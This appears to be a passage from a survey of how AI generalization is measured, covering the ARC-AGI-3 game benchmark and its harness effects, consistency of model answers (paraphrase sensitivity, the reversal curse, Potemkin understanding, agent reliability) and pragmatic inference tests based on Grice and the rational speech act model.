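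The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to measure this with small video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and the game waits for each action. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games and 110 private ones, half for the foundation's own tests of models and half for its competition.

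The designers tried to limit how much players could use knowledge from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and an object that works as a key does not look like one. Each game also has to differ from the others. The designers check whether one program could solve two games while being less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games are probably too similar. They also run a program that presses keys at random for a million steps, and it must not complete any level after the introduction.

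The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took on their first play. If $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the system's count, the score for a completed level is

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2 \qquad \text{when } a_l \ge h_l$$

The baseline is the upper median of the human action counts, and later levels carry more weight. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system needing twice as many actions as people gets only 25% of the credit. If people need 20 actions and a system needs 200, the system gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a system failed most levels or finished them using many more actions than people.

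Scores rose quickly in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, the best system at the March release, scored 0.50% after the foundation rescored it in April. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features. If a system finished every level and exceeded the human action count by the same factor each time, a score of 0.50% would mean it took about 14 times as many actions as the human count, 30.16% about 1.8 times as many, and 62.7% about 1.3 times as many.

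*ARC-AGI-3* argued in spring that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach, and that models could reason only in areas where they already had knowledge. The September scores make the first claim hard to maintain for games of this kind. They are weaker evidence against the second, because the score counts only actions in the test, not what a system learned in training or how long it computed between moves.

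A developer could have a model generate and play thousands of similar games before the test. The model would then need fewer actions in the test because much of its learning had happened earlier, though the people who set the human baseline had also learned a lot before they played. The foundation thinks something like this training happened with the earlier grid puzzles, whether or not the developers intended it. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as the code for green and 6 as the code for magenta, although the prompt did not explain the codes.

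### Does the harness count?

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores differ by 37 points, and the main difference between the runs was the harness, the software around the model. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so a hundred moves produce more than 400,000 cell values. A model can process only a limited amount at once, so in a long game the harness may have to shorten or drop earlier screens. If the model loses the discovery that a certain key opens a gate, it has to use more actions to rediscover it, and the squared penalty magnifies the effect on its score. Such losses may explain much of the gap between the scores, because the features OpenAI designed were for managing context, the material available to the model at each step.

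There is a good argument for crediting the model with the higher score. Human players use their own memory and do not have to reread every screen they have seen. A model with a poor memory system might fail for a reason unrelated to how well it learns, much as chimpanzees might have failed to speak only because of their vocal tracts. OpenAI can also supply its memory features with the model, so users can benefit from both.

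The argument is weaker if the harness contains advice about the test. Suppose it includes instructions to press each key once, note what moved and look for an object the model can control. That is a good way to start an unfamiliar game, but the harness's designers worked it out, not the model. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure this kind of exploration. A general memory system that would work equally well for booking flights does not do the exploring for the model. OpenAI's features seem closer to memory than to advice, though a company can also tune a memory system to suit a benchmark.

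The foundation uses 62.7% for comparison with other models because its standard harness is not built for any one company. That is sensible for comparing models, but the harness people will actually use is better for measuring what a complete system can do. Neither score alone shows how much another model would gain from OpenAI's features. Testing several models with each of several harnesses would help.

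*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) uses a design of this kind. It combines four versions of an agent with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Even a simple harness rule can affect the score. In this harness, each restart counts as an action. The software normally restarts a level after a loss, and the instructions tell the model not to restart by itself, but it sometimes does anyway.

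A high score on public games is weaker evidence of adaptation than one on hidden games, because anyone can study the public games while designing a harness. *Schema*, which describes an agent that learns a game by writing a program that imitates it, reports results on all 25 public games. The competition uses hidden games but limits entrants to one graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. Tests of the leading commercial models use the public games and have no such limits, so scores from the two settings are not comparable.

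### Games from the shop

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues are much less optimistic about machines and new games. In a 2026 paper quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they claim that if a language model plays a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". They argue that systems like those that mastered chess and Go became extremely good at one game but can fail after even small changes to a game's design.

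The article does not link the claim about language models to any particular model. Its only figures are for a curiosity-based reinforcement-learning agent, which may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours, to finish a game. People usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours. The agent makes about 30 presses a second, so the gap would probably be much larger in actions than in hours. But results from an agent that starts with almost no knowledge are weak evidence about a language model trained on a vast amount of text.

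Taken literally, the claim conflicts with the September results. The foundation keeps its official test games private, and GPT-6 Astra did not fail on such games. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, though its training may have included similar games.

The claim is more plausible for commercial games, which are harder in ways that ARC-AGI-3 was designed to avoid. Many are three-dimensional and run in real time, and some do not clearly define winning. *Red Dead Redemption* has missions with definite endings, but its larger aim is to live as a morally troubled outlaw. Designers also rely on what people already know. A player who sees a ladder, a locked gate and a guard can guess what each is for, and Togelius and colleagues consider this lived experience people's main advantage. ARC-AGI-3 omits most of these cues to test how players learn without them, so success on it does not show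 that a model could use such cues as people do.

In 2025, Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which combines a game-playing system with its Gemini language model. The company says SIMA 2 can play three-dimensional games it was not specifically trained on. That would be a step towards what Togelius and colleagues want, but their proposed test is more demanding. It requires a system to play and win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on any of them, in about the time a person needs.

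It would be hard to ensure that a popular game is new to a language model, because players publish guides, maps and solutions within days of its release, and these can end up in the training data. The training data could then include the location of a hidden key, even if the model had never played the game. The test would need games released after the model's training ended, and the model would have to play without internet access.

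## Consistency: giving compatible answers

A model that wins a new game once may lose it on the next attempt, and a single run does not show how often that would happen. Answers to ordinary questions can vary too. Someone who has learned a rule should give compatible answers when a question is repeated, reworded or asked in a logically related form. Output consistency is the degree to which a person or model does this. It compares one learner's answers with each other, whereas error consistency, discussed earlier with the vision tests, compares the mistakes of two observers.

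### Four kinds of consistency

The number 91 looks prime, but it is 7 × 13. The table uses it to show how answers can clash.

| Kind of consistency | Questions | Answers that clash |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Is 91 prime?", asked twice | No, then yes |
| Rewording | "Is 91 prime?" and "Does 91 count as a prime number?" | No, then yes |
| Logic | "Is 7 a factor of 91?" and "Is 91 a multiple of 7?" | Yes, then no |
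| Explanation and use | "What is a prime number?" and "Is 91 prime?" | A correct definition, then yes |

The logic example reverses a relation, but logical consistency also covers negation and transitivity. Someone who says that 91 is prime must reject "91 is not prime", and someone who says that 97 is greater than 91 and that 91 is greater than 89 must accept that 97 is greater than 89.

Consistent answers can all be wrong. A student may call 91 prime however the question is worded, and also deny that 7 divides it. But if a person or model answers both yes and no to the same question, one answer must be wrong, so researchers can detect some errors without knowing the right answer.

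Different answers can also be harmless. If someone asks for any prime number, a model can say 13 today and 29 tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a brainstorming tool would serve its purpose poorly if it produced the same ideas every time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) treats sameness as a problem. When 42 models answered open-ended questions 20 times each, the answers to one prompt had an average similarity of 0.82, and rewording the prompt lowered this only to 0.78.

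Sometimes a new wording changes the meaning, so the answer should change too. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared ratings of scenarios before and after such rewording. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4's by only 0.42. If the new wording mattered, GPT-4's ratings should have moved more.

### Accuracy over repeated runs

Average accuracy does not show how a model's mistakes are spread. Suppose a test has $n$ items and a model answers item $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, independently on each run. Its average accuracy and its chance of answering an item correctly in all of $k$ runs are

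$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{all } k \text{ runs} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}$$

Three systems with 90% average accuracy can differ a great deal over five runs.

| | Right in all five | Right in most of the five | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every item | 59% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Perfect on 80% of items, 0.5 on the rest | 81% | 90% | 99% |
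| Perfect on 90% of items, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The system that scores 0.9 on every item is the least consistent, since its chance of answering an item correctly in all five attempts is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59. Yet it gains the most from a majority vote, because it rarely gets the same item wrong in three or more of five attempts. The system with fixed failures gains nothing from more attempts, but its users can learn which questions not to ask it. The better system depends on whether anyone can check the answers or run the system several times.

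### Rewording and format

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models give the same answer when a prompt is reworded. They used 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. A consistent model should complete "The capital of Kenya is" and "Kenya's capital city is" with the same word. The measure used only relations with one right answer, so two different answers could not both be correct, as the follow-up *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains. Every model did poorly, though the results varied widely between relations.

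Even a prompt's layout can matter, for example whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Question". In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues found that such choices could change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on instructions. The same formats did not suit every model, so comparing models on a single format may favour one by accident. Sclar and colleagues therefore proposed testing a sample of reasonable formats and reporting the range of scores.

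Those results come from older models, but later models' answers still depend on wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. The newest were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, both from 2025. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, one of the 13 models, write the paraphrases. They discarded any that shared too many words with the original question and used two automatic checks to confirm that the others kept the original meaning. They also turned off random sampling so that chance would not cause differences between answers.

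Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

Some of these conflicts were switches between a wrong answer and no answer. On the factual questions, the researchers also recorded when a model declined to answer. GPT-3.5 got 9.1% of one set right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, but its result changed on 21.8%. Changes to or from a correct answer could account for at most 15.9 points of that, if it got no question right both times. The other changes, on at least 5.9% of the questions, must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

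Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs they read asked exactly the same thing. If 4% of paraphrases are faulty, about 18% of sets of five would contain at least one, and this could raise the share of sets with conflicting answers. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% accuracy across versions of grade-school mathematics problems. Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer to each problem, raised accuracy to 93.6%, which suggests that many of the mistakes were scattered. Faghih and colleagues apply this by having a model paraphrase a question and combine its answers to the different versions.

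A model's answers to multiple-choice questions can also depend on the order of the options. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers to a questionnaire about racism when the researchers reversed the options. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, so this result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. Still, testers need to vary the order to tell whether a model is choosing an option for the opinion it expresses or for its position on the list.

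### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a model learns a fact in one direction. They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", so the models could not have learned these facts in pretraining. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others.

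According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), when a prompt gave the second half of a fact and asked for the first, the right name was no more likely than a random one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure with real people. Models can name a celebrity's parent but often fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Such a model lacks an answer that follows directly from another answer it can give, although it has not contradicted itself.

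The likely cause is next-token training. In the sentence about Barrington, her name comes before the film's title, so training makes the title more likely after the name. It doesn't directly reward the model for predicting her name from the title.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) tested this explanation by comparing Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in missing passages using the text on both sides. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task and Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, so the better evidence is that Llama's accuracy rose by about 70 points when the researchers fine-tuned it with an objective that worked in both directions.

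More text of the same kind may not help. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few words or facts are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may appear in the training data only a few times, and always in the same order. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

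A fact in the prompt is easier for a model to reverse than one learned in training. If the prompt contains the sentence about Barrington, the model can process both halves when it answers and does not need a stored link in either direction. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues built new datasets so that pretraining could not provide the answers, and supplied the same facts either by fine-tuning or in the prompt. Models sometimes generalized better from the prompt than from fine-tuning.

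They also combined the two by having a model draw inferences from facts in its prompt, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning data. Models generalized better after fine-tuning on the expanded data. The same models can often reverse a relation stated in their prompt, so the reversal curse is mainly a failure to store facts in a flexible form. People have a milder version of the problem. For example, they find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards.

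### Potemkin understanding

A model can also explain a concept correctly and then misuse it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this after the villages that were supposedly only facades. In their main example, GPT-4o explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completes a poem with a word that does not rhyme and, when asked, says that it does not.

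Their argument starts from exams. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because human misunderstandings are few and regular, a small number of questions can detect them. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if a learner counts $x$ as a valid case of the concept and 0 otherwise, and let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation. A set of questions $S$ is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation $f$ that people actually have,

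$$f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers every question in $S$ correctly but still has the wrong interpretation. An exam that accurately measures people's understanding would then overstate the model's.

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts in three ways:

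- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example fits the concept. The examples included poems from recent competitions, games written by economics students and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating:** writing an example under extra conditions, such as a particular theme and a required word.
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it does or does not fit.

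The published failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing, counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly. The classification figure is double the actual error rate, so that 1 means guessing, and the models classified about 28% of the examples wrongly.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this doubling makes the results look worse. The objection is fair for classification, but the post also halves the other two rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled. Its more serious complaint is that the researchers did not measure how often people fail. Students, for example, can memorize a definition for an exam without being able to use it.

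Research on people supports this complaint. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) note that people who can state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number. So a correct definition is not a true keystone even for people, unless we ignore occasional slips. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The rhyming example is convincing, but we would still need to know how often people make mistakes.

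Task difficulty also matters. The models' unweighted average failure rate on generation tasks was 71% in game theory, 40% in literature and 16% in the psychology of bias. One game theory task asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which neither player can do better without the other doing worse. A student who could define the term might still get this wrong. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that subject.

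Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether a single correct definition was too weak a test of understanding. They required correct classifications as well, and then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions correctly. This improved the results only modestly. But the standard is strict, since a person who applied a concept correctly 90% of the time would answer all ten questions correctly in only 35% of attempts.

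Another test needed no human labels. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, and later classified their own output without being told its source. The classifications conflicted with the original answers in 32% of cases for GPT-4o, about 30% for Claude 3.5 and under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. This is the paper's strongest evidence of inconsistency, because each model was compared only with its own answers. The o3-mini result also suggests that the problem was already much smaller in some models of early 2025.

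In another automated test, models answered questions they had written themselves and then graded the answers. Reasoning models did not do clearly better. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong. This is inconsistent, though many people would need to draw a family tree to answer the question.

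Later work finds similar gaps in newer models, though not in every condition. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared judging whether an answer is acceptable with listing all the acceptable answers. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on listing than on judging in one type of task, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. In another condition, GPT-5.1's gap almost disappeared. Listing is harder for people too. For example, it is easier to recognize the name of a country than to recall the names of all countries.

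Reasoning can even cause a mistake. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would accept technical definitions with essential parts removed. One definition described a standby component but left out that it takes over when the main one fails. GPT-5.2 supplied the missing condition in its reasoning, then accepted the incomplete definition. In 78 cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both accepted a faulty definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. People make a similar mistake when they overlook a missing word in a familiar sentence.

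### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Inconsistency matters more when a model takes actions. If a customer-service agent approves a refund on only three of five attempts, customers with the same claim get different treatment. Rabanser and colleagues measured this inconsistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Each model made five attempts at each task from GAIA, which requires web searches and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service.

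Suppose there are $n$ tasks and the agent succeeds in a share $s_i$ of its runs on task $i$. Their score for outcome consistency then works out as

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-4s_i(1-s_i)\bigr]$$

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and close to 0 if it succeeds about half the time. With many runs, the system that is right 90% of the time on every item would score 0.64, and the one that is right half the time on a fifth of the items and consistent on the rest would score 0.80. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

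Outcome consistency was low across all the models, even though the researchers removed random sampling where they could. Small rounding differences and server load can still change a model's output. The agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Overall reliability also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success. Over 24 months, it improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

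Most agents still performed well when a tool failed or a database changed its format. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different search. The latest models handled rewording modestly better. The score for rewording divides accuracy on the new wordings by accuracy on the old ones, so it may not reflect the offsetting changes that Faghih and colleagues found.

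Greater accuracy can reduce inconsistency without eliminating it. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect model would be consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect. By the formula for repeated runs, an agent with 90% average accuracy has between a 59% and 90% chance of succeeding in all five runs. At 99% accuracy, the range narrows to between 95% and 99%. But over fifty runs it widens to between 61% and 99%, so even a very accurate agent can be unreliable if it does the same job every day.

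The evidence is limited because the researchers ran each benchmark with only one harness and kept only 26 τ-bench tasks after excluding 24 with errors. Web pages can also change between runs, so an agent may not face the same GAIA task twice. There is no human score for comparison, and a person who repeated a long web search five times might not succeed every time either.

### How consistent are people?

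People are inconsistent in well-known ways. One is the framing effect, in which they judge the same facts differently depending on the description. For example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate can sound better than one with a 10% death rate, even to people who understand both percentages.

Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and models the same questions about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove. Across all the questions, the 142 people averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. Guessing would give 50%.

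Changing one word in a question could make both people and models get it wrong. When asked how the temperature of soup would change, they usually answered correctly if the soup was on the stove but often failed if it was on the table. The same people did well when told that the soup gets colder and asked whether it was on the table or the stove. They had the relevant knowledge, but whether they used it depended on which word was missing.

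Lapses of attention don't fully explain these mistakes. Another 70 people answered some questions again later in the session, and their accuracy on the two occasions had a correlation of 0.60. Many repeated their errors and even defended them. Gemma 4 12B was the model that best matched people's results across the types of question, and it scored only 61%. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate but matched people less closely, so a model can be more consistent than people without becoming more like them.

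Group averages can hide this variation. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 items from an earlier round, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with the original ones. With slightly different wording and another 30 people, the correlation was 0.97. These figures show that group averages are stable, but they don't show whether each person would give the same rating twice. Models have a similar pattern. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice, and the answers matched exactly in only 70.5% of cases. But when each model's answers to 35 other repeated items were averaged, the two averages had a correlation of 0.92 across models.

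Some human mistakes about the soup may also come from reading the question sensibly. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their items are somewhat ambiguous. Writers do not usually mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may assume that Ali is heating the soup.

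## Pragmatics: understanding what a speaker means

A reader who is told that Ali put soup on the stove may assume that Ali is heating it, because writers seldom mention a stove for no reason. Pragmatics is the study of such inferences, in which people use the context and the speaker's likely aims to work out more than the words literally mean. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and gets the reply "I wore gloves." The reply means no, although it doesn't literally deny anything. Meaning conveyed in this way is called an implicature.

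### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice set out the standard account of implicature in 1975. He proposed that people expect each other to say what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and made it more specific with four maxims.

| Maxim | What a speaker should do | Example | What the listener infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give enough information, but not too much | "Do you know all these people?" "Some." | She doesn't know all of them |
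| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | A father says "Oh, it is so pleasant here" while his children fight in the back of the car | He finds it unpleasant |
| Relation | Be relevant | "Can you come to my party on Friday?" "I have to work." | He isn't coming |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Did she sing?" "She made sounds that resembled a song." | She sang badly |

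Suppose Esther asks Juan whether he is coming to her party, and he replies that he has to work. His reply doesn't literally answer her question, but Esther assumes that he is cooperating and that the reply must therefore be relevant. Work would keep him from the party, and he can expect her to realize this, so she concludes that he is declining. The father in the car breaks a maxim openly. His remark is so plainly false that the children look for another point to it.

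A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. For example, Juan can add "but I'll come afterwards", and someone can say "Some students passed, in fact all of them did".

Pragmatics is a demanding test of generalization because the same sentence can mean different things in different contexts. "I have to work" means no in reply to Esther's invitation, but yes in reply to "Are you getting up early tomorrow?" This is the reverse of the robustness tests, in which the picture changed but the right answer stayed the same. Nobody could learn every pairing of a sentence with a context, so a listener needs a general way of handling new ones.

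Implicatures vary in how much they depend on context. The word "some" implies "not all" in most conversations, which linguists call a generalized implicature. Juan's reply carries a particularized implicature, which arises only in a specific context.

### A listener who reasons about the speaker

The rational speech act model uses probabilities to specify how confident a listener should be in an implicature, which Grice's account does not do. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes the model's three parts. A literal listener considers only what the words mean. A speaker chooses words by how well they would inform that listener. A pragmatic listener infers from the words what such a speaker probably meant.

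Suppose a teacher who knows the results says "Some students passed." Either some but not all of them passed, or all of them did, and the listener initially considers both equally likely. The sentence is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener $L_0$ gives each a probability of 0.50. If the teacher had said "All students passed," $L_0$ would give the second case a probability of 1.

With no cost for using one word over another, the speaker $S_1$ chooses word $u$ to describe situation $s$ with probability

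$$P_{S_1}(u \mid s) = \frac{P_{L_0}(s \mid u)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{u'} P_{L_0}(s \mid u')^{\alpha}}$$

The number $\alpha$, called rationality, controls how strongly the speaker favours the more informative word. If only some students passed, "all" would be false, so the speaker always says "some". If everyone passed, the listener would believe this with probability 0.5 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all", so with $\alpha = 1$ the speaker says "some" with probability $0.5/(0.5+1) = 1/3$.

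The pragmatic listener $L_1$ applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities:

$$P_{L_1}(\text{some but not all} \mid \text{"some"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

Reasoning about the speaker raises the listener's belief in "some but not all" from 0.50 to 0.75. With $\alpha = 4$, the belief would rise to 0.94, because a speaker that careful would rarely say "some" if "all" were true.

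The listener's background knowledge also matters. If the test was easy and she was 90% sure that everyone had passed, hearing "some" raises her belief in "some but not all" only from 10% to 19%. The calculation also assumes that the teacher knows every result. If the teacher has marked only half the papers, she could not have said "all", so the listener can infer little about the rest from "some".

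### The first tests of language models

Ruis and colleagues tested models on 600 short exchanges in which the implied answer is yes or no. For most models, they added "which means yes" to one copy of an exchange and "which means no" to another, then checked which copy the model assigned a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, scored 57.7%, or 68.7% when the prompt included five solved examples.

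Models fine-tuned with a separate instruction for every example did much better than those fine-tuned on dialogue or on tasks that shared one instruction per dataset, which stayed close to chance. The clearest evidence comes from a Cohere model with 52 billion weights. With five examples in the prompt, it scored 65.1% before the first kind of fine-tuning and 75.4% after it. OpenAI had not published how it trained its models, so the cause of their success is less certain.

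GPT-4 scored 81.8% without examples and 86.5% when the prompt showed it how to reason step by step. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." When GPT-4 answered directly, it got this wrong with all six wordings of the prompt. When it wrote out its reasoning, it usually concluded that there is a bus, but an unreliable one. Particularized implicatures were often harder than generalized ones for both people and models, and the gap between GPT-4's scores on the two kinds remained large.

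In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) also looked at which wrong answers people and models chose. Their multiple-choice items covered seven phenomena: polite deceit, indirect requests, irony, broken conversational maxims, metaphor, humour and whether two sentences form a coherent story. In one item, Leslie asks Jane about the man she was with last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The correct answer is that Jane does not want to discuss him. The literal answer is that she thinks the latte is the best in town, and another wrong answer is that the man makes unbelievable lattes.

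The two best models, Flan-T5 XL and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, were highly accurate overall. When they were wrong, they usually chose the literal answer, as people did, so they were not just matching words. But models did poorly on humour, irony and broken conversational maxims. In one joke, Martha buys a whole chocolate pie. When the attendant offers to cut it into four or eight pieces, she says, "Four pieces, please; I'm on a diet." Getting the joke requires knowing that the number of pieces does not change the amount of pie.

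### Prompts, scales and exaggeration

By 2025, a better prompt could remove much of the weakness on irony and broken maxims. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave GPT-4o 520 items from the same collection, leaving out humour and coherence. They told the model to give only an answer, to reason step by step, or to reason after reading a short summary of Grice's theory. The table gives the percentage correct.

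| | Answer only | Step by step | Grice's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite deceit | 97 | 93 | 97 |
| Metaphor | 88 | 90 | 96 |
| Indirect requests | 93 | 90 | 95 |
| Irony | 69 | 86 | 92 |
| Broken maxims | 76 | 78 | 89 |
| All items | 84.2 | 87.7 | 94.0 |

With the summary, GPT-4o did better overall than the people Hu and colleagues had tested. A summary of relevance theory, a rival to Grice's account, worked nearly as well, at 93.5%. According to relevance theory, listeners look for an interpretation whose effect on their thinking is worth the effort of reaching it.

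It is less clear why the summaries helped. Sato and colleagues also invented a theory in which the meaning of an utterance depends mainly on how far apart the speaker and listener are standing. Describing this theory gave 86.9%, well below Grice's 94.0%. But naming it without describing it gave 90.0%, almost the same as the 90.2% for naming Grice's theory. So the name of a theory may help only by drawing attention to interpretation. Describing the invented theory is also an imperfect control, because it means telling the model to consider something irrelevant. A fairer control would be an everyday instruction, such as "consider what the speaker wants the listener to understand."

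Multiple-choice items have one intended answer, but much of what people say is a matter of degree. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a party game to measure this. A speaker sees a scale, such as hot (0) to cold (100), and a secret number on it, then gives a clue to help a listener guess the number. For 70 on this scale, one clue was "early winter", and people guessed 76.3 on average. The experiment had 708 human participants and used 50 scales with two secret numbers each, collecting 40 guesses per clue.

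As listeners, the best models were nearly as accurate as people, and their average guesses usually correlated above 0.9 with people's. People's guesses varied more, but this is weak evidence that the models misunderstood. Forty people can each be quite sure of a number for early winter and still disagree with one another, whereas repeated guesses from one model come from a single system.

The researchers also built the rational speech act model into the language models, treating each one as the literal listener. This improved the clues the models gave but did not significantly improve their accuracy in guessing numbers, possibly because a listener can do well just by judging how cold early winter is, whereas a speaker has to compare how someone else would interpret different clues.

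Understanding exaggeration requires both knowledge and reasoning. If a friend complains that her new kettle cost a thousand dollars, listeners know that kettles rarely cost that much and infer that she thought it was too expensive. Round numbers also tend to be approximate, so "fifty dollars" suggests a less exact price than "fifty-one dollars". In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on both effects and found striking differences. They tested the parts of the inference separately and traced the differences to how the models reasoned with their knowledge, such as the usual price of a kettle, rather than to the knowledge itself.

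Requests to an assistant often contain implicatures too. Someone who writes "I don't know how to start this assignment" probably wants help starting it. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, distinguished indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance, and remarks that express a feeling, such as "That was surprisingly fun." In their first experiment, larger models' interpretations of such messages were closer to people's. In the second, people rated replies as more relevant and better when the prompt had made the user's implied aim explicit. In the third, new participants chose between pairs of replies and more often preferred those produced with such prompts. The prompts included extra guidance for the model, so Hota and Jokinen do not treat the improvement as a measure of the model's own skill with implicature.

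### More reasoning, more literal answers

Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 and GPT-4o with implied meaning, but more reasoning can make a model more literal. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept each model's weights fixed and varied how much it reasoned before answering. In a typical item, the model had to decide whether someone who says "Some boys play" thinks that other boys don't. Answering yes is pragmatic, and answering no is literal. Other items used "or", which usually implies "not both".

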